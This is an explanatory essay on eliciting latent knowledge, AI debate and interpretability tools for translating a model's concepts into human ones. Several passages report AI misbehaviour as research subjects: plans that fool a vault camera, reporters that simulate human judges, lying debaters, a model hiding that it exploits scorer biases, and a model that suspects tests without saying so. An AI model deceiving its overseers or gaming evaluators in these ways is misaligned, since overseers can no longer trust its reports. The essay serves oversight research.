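# Debate as a Way to Translate an AI Model's Concepts into Human Ones

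## Latent knowledge, ontologies and debate

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows, including facts that the people asking cannot check. Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person who could not have answered it alone picks the winner. The researcher Paul Christiano helped develop both ideas, which are motivated by a worry about what happens once people can no longer check an AI system's work themselves.

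A capable model may not represent the world with the concepts people use, so anyone who wants to extract its knowledge from its internal states must first work out what those states represent. Debate might help if the debaters can explain the states in terms the judge understands.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced the problem with a story about a diamond. The diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building whose sensors and remotely operated devices can stop very sophisticated thieves. They are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system runs the building. The system's core is a predictor that takes in the camera's recording so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People rate these predicted videos,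 and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then looks through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best rating.

The ratings depend on what the camera will show. This does no harm for simple plans, because a person can follow every step. But a thorough enough search may find plans that swap the diamond for a convincing fake or put a picture of it in front of the lens, and these can get ratings as high as plans that keep the diamond safe.

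A predictor's forecasts can give us reason to think it "knows" about the tampering. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. A predictor that correctly forecasts the rip, and the bare pedestal behind it, must have computed something that depends on the theft. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, so they use informal criteria. The most telling is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and improves the model's predictions. They also stick to clear cases, such as a thief swapping the diamond for a fake, and avoid doubtful ones, such as someone replacing its atoms one by one over many years, where it is unclear whether this counts as robbery. This is a reasonable way to avoid a hard philosophical question as long as proposed solutions keep failing on the clear cases,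 but it would give little guidance about a method that failed only on the doubtful ones.

Installing more cameras might work for a while, but it commits the owner to an arms race with their own security system. Asking the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal looks better, because an honest "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody ever found out how the plan worked.

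More data would not always close the gap. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a drone that streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human operator. The drone and the operator have the same observations, but the raw laser points mean nothing to the operator, while the drone's model can use them to infer the size and shape of nearby objects. On their account, the fact need only be latent for the person asking, meaning that this person cannot observe it directly. The model may observe it directly or may only be better at inferring it.

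This limits what developers can reward in training. In Friedl and colleagues' other example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers can mark an answer about temperature right or wrong, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so they cannot reward an answer about sunshine for being true, however good the system's guess is.

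### Two descriptions of one diamond

An ontology is the set of concepts and relations that a person or a model uses to represent the world. Christiano and colleagues compare two ontologies by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which and probabilities give the strength of each dependence. Real neural networks are messier, but they argue that a method for getting honest answers should still work in this simpler case.

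The human's network has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network instead has a separate variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever lies at that position. Both networks can represent the same theft correctly, but no single variable in the predictor's network corresponds to the human's "where the diamond is".

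A translation map connects them. It is a function that takes the state of the model's latent concepts (the internal variables or patterns that stand for things in the world) and returns the values of the human concepts. In this example, the map is easy to write down. Let v(p) be what the predictor places at position p, and let R(p) be the human name for the region that contains p. The map finds the position where v(p) is "diamond" and returns R(p). If the predictor is unsure, the map adds up probabilities, so the probability of "inside the SmartVault" is the sum of the probabilities that the diamond is at each position within the walls.

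Even in this example, R cannot be a fixed list of coordinates, because a robber's pack moves. The map has to find the pack among the predictor's other variables before it can check whether the diamond is in it. The example also makes the problem easier by assuming that "diamond" is one of the values the predictor stores. If the predictor stored only atoms, the map would have to recognize a diamond in an arrangement of atoms.

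Christiano and colleagues expect harder cases than a model that reasons about atoms. A model might forecast events from abstractions about whole societies that make no reference to what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the model's internal patterns are neither finer-grained nor coarser-grained versions of human concepts and people have no ready words for them. They admit that they cannot say in general what the correct map from the model's concepts to human ones is, or even why one should exist. Their intuition is that the model and the human both predict well because their concepts correspond somehow to the same reality, so a correct map would go from the model's concepts to reality and then to the human's.

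Ontology identification is the problem of finding the correct translation map between a model's ontology and a human one. When ARC announced the ELK report, it presented this problem as the core difficulty the report discusses. But the report itself leaves open whether ontology identification makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK, because a trained model might also contain goal-directed processes of its own, which a map between two sets of concepts would not address.

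The problem is older than the name ELK. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considered an agent whose goal refers to the movement of atoms and whose model of physics then becomes quantum. He proposed preserving the goal by mapping the new ontology back to the old one. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, illustrated the difficulty with a machine meant to make diamonds: there is no general rule for finding what represents diamonds in an arbitrary program that predicts a webcam's signal, and a machine that aims at pictures of diamonds can put pictures in front of the webcam.

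### Two reporters with the same score

A reporter is a system that developers train to answer human questions from the model's internal states. Christiano and colleagues' simplest design adds a second output to the predictor. This output shares all of the predictor's computation for inferring what is happening, but produces answers instead of video. Developers train it on scenes simple enough for people to be confident about what happened, and hope it will still answer honestly about scenes that people cannot follow.

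That hope has some basis, because the predictor already has to understand the scene, and putting that understanding into human language may well be the most natural way to answer. A reporter that does so is a direct translator. It applies the correct translation map and reads the answer off the result.

But another reporter, the human simulator, would do just as well in training. It works out what a person who saw the predicted video and the actions would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The two reporters give different answers in the example of the thief with the screen. The table gives their answers to the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

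| What happens | What a person sees on the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief puts up the screen in plain view and takes the diamond | The screen going up | No | No |
| The thief puts up the screen unnoticed and takes the diamond; the screen later rips | An empty pedestal behind the tear | No | No |
| The thief puts up the screen unnoticed and takes the diamond; the screen holds | The diamond | No | Yes |

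The two reporters give different answers only in the last row, and that row cannot go into the training data with a correct label because the people who write the labels would write "yes". On the other rows the reporters give identical answers, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Training on these labels therefore does not favour the direct translator. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it copies them and gets a lower loss than the direct translator, which gives the true answer.

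This argument shows only that training does not rule out a human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues do not claim that training will produce one. The possibility is enough to concern them because they are looking for a method that works in the worst case. As the table shows, a human simulator approves plans that fool the camera, and the owner installed the reporter to catch those plans.

Later work applies the distinction to language models rather than imaginary vaults. In its account of ELK, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) hypothesizes that a model can have internal features that track the truth while its outputs target whatever its evaluator can currently observe. As evidence that models have knowledge to elicit, it cites earlier findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can recover truth-related information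 from a model's internal activity without labelled examples. Neither finding shows which kind of reporter a given training method would produce.

### The rules of debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each debater is trained to maximize its chance of winning. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange follows a single line of argument down to a leaf claim, a statement that the judge must decide without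 further help. Irving and his coauthors hope that honest debaters will win because they assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The arguing is mainly for training. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the systems can simply state their answers. Other researchers use "debate" to mean a discussion among several models that ends in a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes this from debate before a judge. Only the version with a judge matters for translating concepts, because only that version requires someone to follow the arguments and decide.

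To test whether an opponent helps the judge, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, the consultant. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned the consultant one of two answers to defend, the correct one half of the time, and let the judge ask questions. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could read as much argument per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst-case version of ordinary training on human ratings, where a model can learn to sound truthful if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones.

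Later experiments have also compared debate with consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) both assign the consultant a side and give it three rounds to argue. Elasky and colleagues instead use "open" consultancy, in which the system defends its own answer. Assigning sides makes consultancy a weak baseline, because the consultant must defend a falsehood half of the time, and debate may outperform it partly for that reason.

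The judge in the vacation example already knows what a passport is, but in the SmartVault the evidence that matters lies in the predictor's variables. A debater who says that the diamond is gone would have to persuade the judge that some of those variables represent the diamond. Christiano and colleagues considered debate and concluded that it would not solve ELK in the worst case. It remains an open question how well debate would work with the models people actually build, and whether arguments that a person can follow can supply the translation map well enough that a reporter trained on the verdicts would still answer correctly when the screen hides the theft.

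## How a debate could tie a model's concepts to human ones

Suppose the predictor forecasts a video in which the diamond stays on its pedestal, and the owner wants to know whether it will really be there. Two AI systems with access to the predictor's internal state could debate the question in these steps:

1. The owner asks in human terms: "Will the diamond be in the vault?"
2. Alice answers yes and Bob answers no. Each explains how the predictor's internal state supports the answer. Bob might argue that a certain group of variables represents the diamond, and that their values place it in a thief's pack.
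3. Alice attacks one link in this argument. She might argue that those variables represent a glass copy.
4. Bob defends the link with narrower claims. Alice disputes one of them, and they go on like this until they reach a leaf claim.
5. The judge rules on the leaf claim, and that ruling decides the debate.

If this works, the owner gets an answer and an argument about which of the predictor's variables represent the diamond. For it to work, the honest debater must usually win and the judge must be able to decide the leaf claims. Theorists have strong results about when honest debaters win, but most of these results assume that the judge can decide those claims.

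### Why the honest debater should win

A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent can choose where to attack. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a cat that only the debaters can see. Alice truthfully says that the cat's green eye is at the centre of a small rectangle. Bob, who claims that the animal is a dog, replies that the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits the surrounding pixels, and Alice can refute it by revealing one of those pixels to the judge. When Irving and colleagues played this game informally, they found it extremely difficult to lie.

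The rules also favour honesty. A debater can win by exposing a single flaw, even if the opponent's other arguments go unanswered. Neither debater has to lie, because both may give the same answer.

The full case for an answer is a tree of every argument, every reply to it, and every reply to those replies. The tree is far too large to show anyone, and a debate follows only one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that this path is evidence about the whole tree, because the loser would have taken a better path if there had been one. They compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur can't evaluate professional moves but can count the final score and learn which player is probably stronger.

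The inference fails if the debaters are weak. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gave the example of a debater who claims that there are no black swans. If only one exists and the opponent cannot find it, the debater wins with a false claim.

To work out which questions debate could settle in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can answer only questions it can solve in that time. If an AI system gives it a proposed solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as with a large Sudoku.

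An opponent extends the judge's reach further. Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's ruling on question q after Alice's statement x and Bob's reply y, with 1 for a win by Alice. Alice can force a win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when there is a statement x that wins against every reply y. The judge never has to search through the possible statements, because the debaters do that. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to every question in PSPACE. This is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes whether the first player can win a game of Go with a turn limit, and what state a simulated physical system reaches after exponentially many steps.

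To settle a debate about how many primes there are below some enormous number, the judge only has to add, subtract and test whether one number is prime. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this with the half Bob chose, and keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

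Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, and the proof assumes a judge who never errs and debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) relaxed the second assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The honest debater in the original scheme might have to simulate an exponential number of steps, so they designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that these protocols solve a more limited class of problems. Beyond that class, a debater might win with an obfuscated argument, a false argument with so many steps that neither debater can find the flaw.

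The judge's workload can be very small. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the computation uses s logic gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, mostly to find out which step Bob chose. The paper gives a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input. The number of bits grows slowly with the size of the computation, and a billion gates would take about 33.

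### A thousand cells

The halving method from the prime-counting debate also works on a predictor's internal state, at least in a toy case. Suppose the predictor divides the vault and its surroundings into 1,000 cells and stores what each one contains. Alice claims that 12 cells in the vault contain diamond. Bob claims that none do, because the object on the pedestal is glass.

Alice splits the grid into two halves of 500 cells and states a count for each, say 12 and 0. The judge checks that these add up to her total. Bob then picks a half where his count differs from hers. There must be one, because if they agreed about both halves they would agree about the total. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single cell, which takes ten rounds. Alice claims that this cell contains diamond, and Bob claims it contains glass. The judge reads the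 cell and decides who is right. A grid of a million cells would take 20 rounds.

Halving saves the judge much more work than it saves Bob. Suppose Alice is wrong about just one cell and Bob does not know which. If he guesses which half contains the error each time, his chance of being right ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000, so he may have to check every cell to find the error reliably.

Li and colleagues analyse this difficulty by asking how sensitive a claim is to errors in the claims that support it. In their example, Alice's claim is true if most of the published papers in a field support it. If she reports that two thirds do and her claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support do not support it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one at random. But if she reports that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single error would overturn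 the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50.

Their protocol lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile. They proved that, for problems that break down into claims that can tolerate some errors, honesty is then each debater's best strategy whatever the opponent does. An exact count of cells tolerates no errors, so the owner would do better to ask whether most of the cells in a small region of the pedestal contain diamond. If Alice says that nearly all of them do when most do not, Bob can expose her by sampling a few.

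### Reading the last cell

The example assumes that the judge can read a cell. In a real predictor, the cell would probably hold a list of numbers rather than the word "diamond". The judge would have to see the true numbers and know what they stand for.

Seeing a predictor's numbers is the easier part, because developers can print them out so that debaters cannot lie about them. This matters because, as Irving and colleagues warn, debate works only if the debaters cannot falsify the evidence they reveal. There is no point in debating whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. Their experiment with images of handwritten digits met this condition. Two programs saw an image and argued for different digits by revealing pixels one at a time to a judge, which was a small neural network. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them. The judge identified 59.4%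 of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters picked the six, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and on 74.4% if any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

But the researchers had trained their judge to recognize digits from scattered pixels, and nobody has trained the SmartVault's owner to read the predictor's numbers. If she knew that 0.83 in a certain position meant "diamond", she would already have part of the translation map. Halving reduces a question about 1,000 cells to a question about one, but somebody still has to translate that cell.

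The halving also relies on the judge and the predictor sharing the concept of position. Irving and colleagues note that this kind of debate needs some way to specify subsets that the judge understands. If each of the predictor's variables mixed information from all over the building, there might be no set of variables for "the left half of the room".

The theorems do not help with this, because they assume the judge can settle the last step. In the prime-counting debate, the judge knows what a prime is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) let the judge read any bit of the input directly. Li and colleagues represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that rules on any question it receives.

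A judge can sometimes decide a debate without knowing what the words mean. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, before a judge who has never studied it. The debaters agree that the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that left adjoints and forgetful functors are both unique. If Alice then denies that the free functor is unique, the judge can see that she is wrong. Similarly, a judge who accepts that every cell with a certain pattern of numbers contains "zib", and that cell 417 has the pattern, could conclude that cell 417 contains zib. But the judge still wouldn't know whether zib is diamond. Irving and colleagues also question whether people are any good at checking logic that contains unfamiliar words, and they point out that people constantly reason with concepts that nobody can reduce to formal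 rules.

A judge can look up the meaning of a human term, but no reference work defines a predictor's variables. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described a trial debate about quantum computing before a judge from outside the field. If a debater had given a false definition of a technical term, the opponent could have pointed to Wikipedia.

The debaters could still argue about what the variables mean, using evidence that the judge can check. Alice might show that a cell had the same pattern of numbers on fifty past occasions when a jeweller tested the stone and found it to be diamond. Bob could object that the pattern might mean "looks like diamond on camera", which would also fit all fifty occasions. To win, he would have to find a case where the two interpretations give different answers and the judge can tell which is right, such as a clumsy theft in which someone left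 an obvious fake. An opponent is most useful for translation here, because Bob has a strong reason to look for such cases and the judge might never think of them. An opponent does not help when the two interpretations differ only in cases that the judge cannot check.

### A verdict, a transcript and a translation map

A debate about the diamond gives the owner a verdict and a transcript. Neither is a map that translates the model's concepts into human ones, though people sometimes talk as if either one were.

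The verdict answers one question about one situation. That is enough for an owner who only wants to reject a bad plan, as long as she has good reason to think the debaters were strong enough and the judge got the leaf claim right. To evaluate the next plan, she needs another debate or a system trained on earlier verdicts.

A debate's transcript contains reasons for the verdict. Irving suggested in the Future of Life Institute interview that people who care about a question could judge some debates themselves to learn the reasons for the answer. Debate grew out of his thinking about explanation. He had considered training one system to explain another's answers, but the explanations might need explaining too, and he could see no end to this. After the Go program AlphaGo succeeded by playing against itself, Irving realized that each system could instead look for flaws in the previous one's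 output. This would turn the process into a zero-sum game that machine learning might play well. In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues add that people may not want answers that cannot be explained, even from a stronger system, because such a system may be less trustworthy.

But an argument can be sound without describing how the model reached its output. Bob could prove that the diamond is gone by pointing to variables that the predictor didn't use to forecast the video. In the interview, Irving acknowledged that a debater's arguments might be rationalizations. Before treating a transcript as an explanation of the model, researchers would have to test its faithfulness, or how well it describes the computation that produced the output. For example, they could change the variables Bob named and see whether the forecast changes as his argument implies.

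The 2018 paper contains little on this point, and its main text never uses the word "interpretability", the usual name for the study of how a network's internal workings produce its outputs. Its most relevant proposal is to let each debater see the other's activations, the numbers that the other's network computed at earlier steps. Irving and colleagues expected this to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute".

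By the time of the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving thought that interpretability had a large role to play. He thought Bob should be able to point to Alice's thoughts and show that she believed one thing while saying another. Without such a tool, Bob could accuse her of anything, and the judge would have no way to check. Irving also expected an advanced system's thoughts to be so complex that people might need something like debate just to describe them. He was talking about the debaters' thoughts, but the predictor's thoughts pose the same difficulty.

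A translation map would have to cover situations that nobody has debated. Even if each of the 1,000 cells either contained diamond or didn't, the grid would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and a verdict gives the answer for only one of them. Turning verdicts into a map requires a general rule that fits them and a reason to trust that rule in cases no judge can check. A transcript may suggest a rule, such as "this pattern of numbers means diamond". But the judge has only accepted that rule for one cell in one debate, where Alice may have left it unchallenged because she had better things to attack.

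### Recognizing the right map

The debaters could also argue about the map itself. The owner could ask which of two proposed maps is correct, instead of whether the diamond is in the vault. This would be a good plan if people could recognize the correct map, and Christiano and colleagues give some reason to hope that they could.

They imagine that people have a model that predicts extremely well but contains none of the familiar variables, such as "diamond" or "robber". They compare this to receiving the code for our universe from aliens who are simulating it. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the underlying rules themselves. With the code and a computer to run it on, they might need only a few years to work out how its parts correspond to everyday things. Once they found the true correspondence, it might be obviously right, and their understanding might "click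 into place". Developers could then use the correspondence to train a reporter.

A codebreaker who finds the key to a long message in a simple substitution cipher knows at once that it is right, because almost any other key gives gibberish. But that key has only 26 entries, and a long message tests most of them many times. A map from a model's concepts to human ones could be far larger. According to Christiano and colleagues, the hardest cases are those where a human concept is a very complicated function of the model's internal state, and the worst of these are where the map is more complex than the predictor itself. A map with that much freedom can easily produce the structure people hope to find, even if the model doesn't contain it.

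Christiano and colleagues therefore want to describe how people would recognize the correct correspondence for any model they might receive, rather than hope that people would simply know. They do not expect anyone to have time to carry out the full procedure, but they want to be convinced that a team of people with enough time, or a tree of debates, could do it. They also mention amplification, a related method in which a person breaks a question into smaller ones for AI systems to answer.

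A debate could help tie a model's concepts to human ones by exposing contradictions. If Alice proposed a map that sometimes put the diamond both on the pedestal and in the thief's pack at the same time, Bob could find a state with that contradiction, and the judge could reject the map after looking at that state alone. Christiano and colleagues expect such consistency checks to help people choose between interpretations of a model. They also consider a form of debate in which the participants propose whole models of the world and people test them against the training data, although a single move in such a debate might be about as large as the debater's own network.

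However, consistency is not enough, because a human simulator can also be consistent. People rarely believe that a diamond is in two places at once. The judge would also need to tell whether a map points to a diamond already represented in the predictor's variables or constructs one from scratch. Christiano and colleagues think a complete definition of the necessary checks would itself be a plausible solution to ELK, but they do not have such a definition.

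## Getting claims about a model's internal states into the debate

Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether the diamond will be in the vault, and neither shows the judge anything from inside the predictor. Bob points out that the guards change shifts at nine, that the video flickers two minutes later, and that thieves have hidden behind painted screens before. The judge rules for him. Bob may well be right, but the argument was about guards and thieves, so the owner still doesn't know which of the predictor's variables stand for the diamond.

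The rules of debate don't prevent this. A debater wins by making claims the judge accepts, and a judge tends to accept claims that fit what she already believes about the world. If the predictor represents the theft in terms that match no human word, describing those terms persuasively is harder than telling a familiar story about a burglary. Starting every sentence with "the predictor represents" doesn't help if nobody can check those claims.

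Language models sometimes give wrong accounts of themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether its answer depended on the hint. By design, the hint changed the answer about half of the time, but the model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases.

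### Copies of the model as debaters

Developers could build both debaters from the predictor itself, so that Alice and Bob compute much the same things as the predictor when they look at a scene. They could also allow cross-examination, in which Bob questions a fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the argument and does not know which answer would help her. If the copy says the stone is glass, Bob can quote it to the judge. This catches a debater who changes her answers to help her case, but it fails if training has taught every copy to describe the vault as a human onlooker would, because the copies will all give the same answer.

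Sharing weights seems to help a model learn to describe its own workings. Li, Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one text, replace some of its activations with those from another text, and see whether the output changes. For example, they might replace activations from "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether the output changes from "France" to "Italy". A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on such experiments predicted the exact outcome for Qwen3-8B 64.0% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another company, was right 54.1% of the time after training on the same task. Without the training, Qwen3-8B was right 5.0% of the time.

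Li, Guo and colleagues call this advantage privileged access, but a closely related model can have it too. In another experiment, they trained several models to describe what the activations of Llama-3.1-8B represent, and scored each description by how well it predicted where the same pattern would be active. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 out of 100 on its own activations, and the older Llama-3-8B scored 49.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 33.8, even with extra training to align its activations with the smaller model's. The researchers think performance depends on how similar the two models' activations are. If so, a powerful outside debater might interpret the predictor's activations less well than a copy of the predictor would.

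The correct answers for this training came from existing interpretability tools and from running the patching experiments, so a model trained this way is a fast substitute for experiments researchers already know how to do. Alice could use it to guess which of ten thousand possible experiments is worth showing the judge. She would still have to run that experiment, and Li, Guo and colleagues write that people must check such self-descriptions against more rigorous techniques when the stakes are high.

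### Probes, features and a dead salmon

Irving wanted Bob to be able to point to Alice's thoughts, which requires interpretability tools. In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger listed debate combined with such tools among proposals for building safe advanced AI. Debaters today would have more tools.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. The owner could label a few thousand scenes "diamond" or "no diamond", train a probe on them, and let Alice show its output to the judge. Bob could object that the probe has only learned to detect whether there appears to be a diamond, or that the predictor never uses the information the probe found.

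A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, a large dictionary of patterns called features, and represents each activation as a combination of a few of them. Someone then has to name the features, usually by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly, and the dictionary may lack the feature that matters. Researchers are also developing "lenses" that read out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier lenses do, mostly by discarding groups of activations that give poor readings. They ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

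All these tools can find things that are not there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points to similar results in AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A judge who saw only Alice's evidence could not tell whether her finding was false in the same way. Bob could run her method on a random network and, if it finds a diamond there too, show the judge. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against explicit rival hypotheses about what the network computes, and Bob has good reason to supply them because he wins by beating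 Alice's hypothesis.

### Translating activations into text

A probe or a feature gives the judge a labeled number. Several groups have instead trained language models to take activations as input and describe them in ordinary sentences, which are much closer to what a debate needs.

In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer any question about another model's activations. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. It learns from conversations about activations whose content the researchers know, from yes-or-no classification tasks, and from predicting the text that surrounded an activation. The owner could give such an oracle the predictor's activations and ask whether the diamond is in the vault.

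The oracle's answer might have little to do with what the predictor believes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text. In the vault, an oracle that did this could be a human simulator. An oracle may also fail to report a concept that the activation contains, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such blind spots for particular concepts. The question can also influence the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked whether a model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment, and presented the two options in both orders because an oracle may be biased towards whichever it reads last.

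Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their system takes a single activation h, the list of numbers a model computes at one word or word fragment, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, describes h in a few short paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only that description and tries to recover h. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that the second copy is there because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can directly mark a description right or wrong.

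Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet breaks off. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor keeps learning to use them. If ĥ is the reconstruction, both are trying to minimize the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the copy. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

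FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The summaries alone gave about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is still 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor ignored the text. The training is expensive: going from 0.38 to 0.71 on Gemma-3-27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

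### Testing the translations

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a private code in which "Tuesday" stands for a diamond. In some early runs that skipped the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the scores rose. To look for a subtler code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the finished system's descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, and the gap did not grow during training.

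This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but it would not reveal a shift in meaning that survives translation. If the verbalizer wrote "diamond" for anything that looks like a diamond on camera, the reconstructor could learn that meaning, and translating the word into the French "diamant" would not make the reconstruction worse.

A more direct test of faithfulness is to change a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". In the description, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor, scaled the difference between the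 two outputs, and added it to the model's activation. When the scaling was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the method succeeded only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

The edit may only have made the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had been planning, but another experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with instructions that showed a reward for even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they edited the description so that even numbers earned a penalty, the model became much more likely to give an odd number, and a random edit had less effect. The researchers had only replaced "reward" with "penalty", so the edit seems to have changed how the model understood the situation.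 However, the setting is fragile, and the original behaviour doesn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, the verbalizer claimed that a passage about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle, but the passage never mentions it. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby words were more reliable than claims that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers could measure these errors by checking the descriptions against the passage, but there is no comparable text for checking a claim about what the model believes.

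The researchers therefore tested such claims indirectly. The verbalizer's descriptions sometimes suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed signs of suspicion, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any. Only 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work showed the signs, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The signs also tended to become rarer when the researchers made the test questions more realistic. So the descriptions seem to track something like suspicion, although the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects anything.

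The most practical test used a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents had to find out what was wrong with it. Agents with the verbalizer could identify the underlying cause without seeing the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The verbalizer's results depended heavily on which layer it was trained on. The output of one trained on a later layer included some of the individual biases but never connected them to the scoring system.

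Anthropic researchers also used the verbalizer to audit Opus 4.6 before its release. It gave them hypotheses, which they checked by other methods, and they advise treating any single claim in a description with scepticism. Because the verbalizer writes about 500 words or word fragments for each activation, running it on everything a model produces during reinforcement learning would take too much computation.

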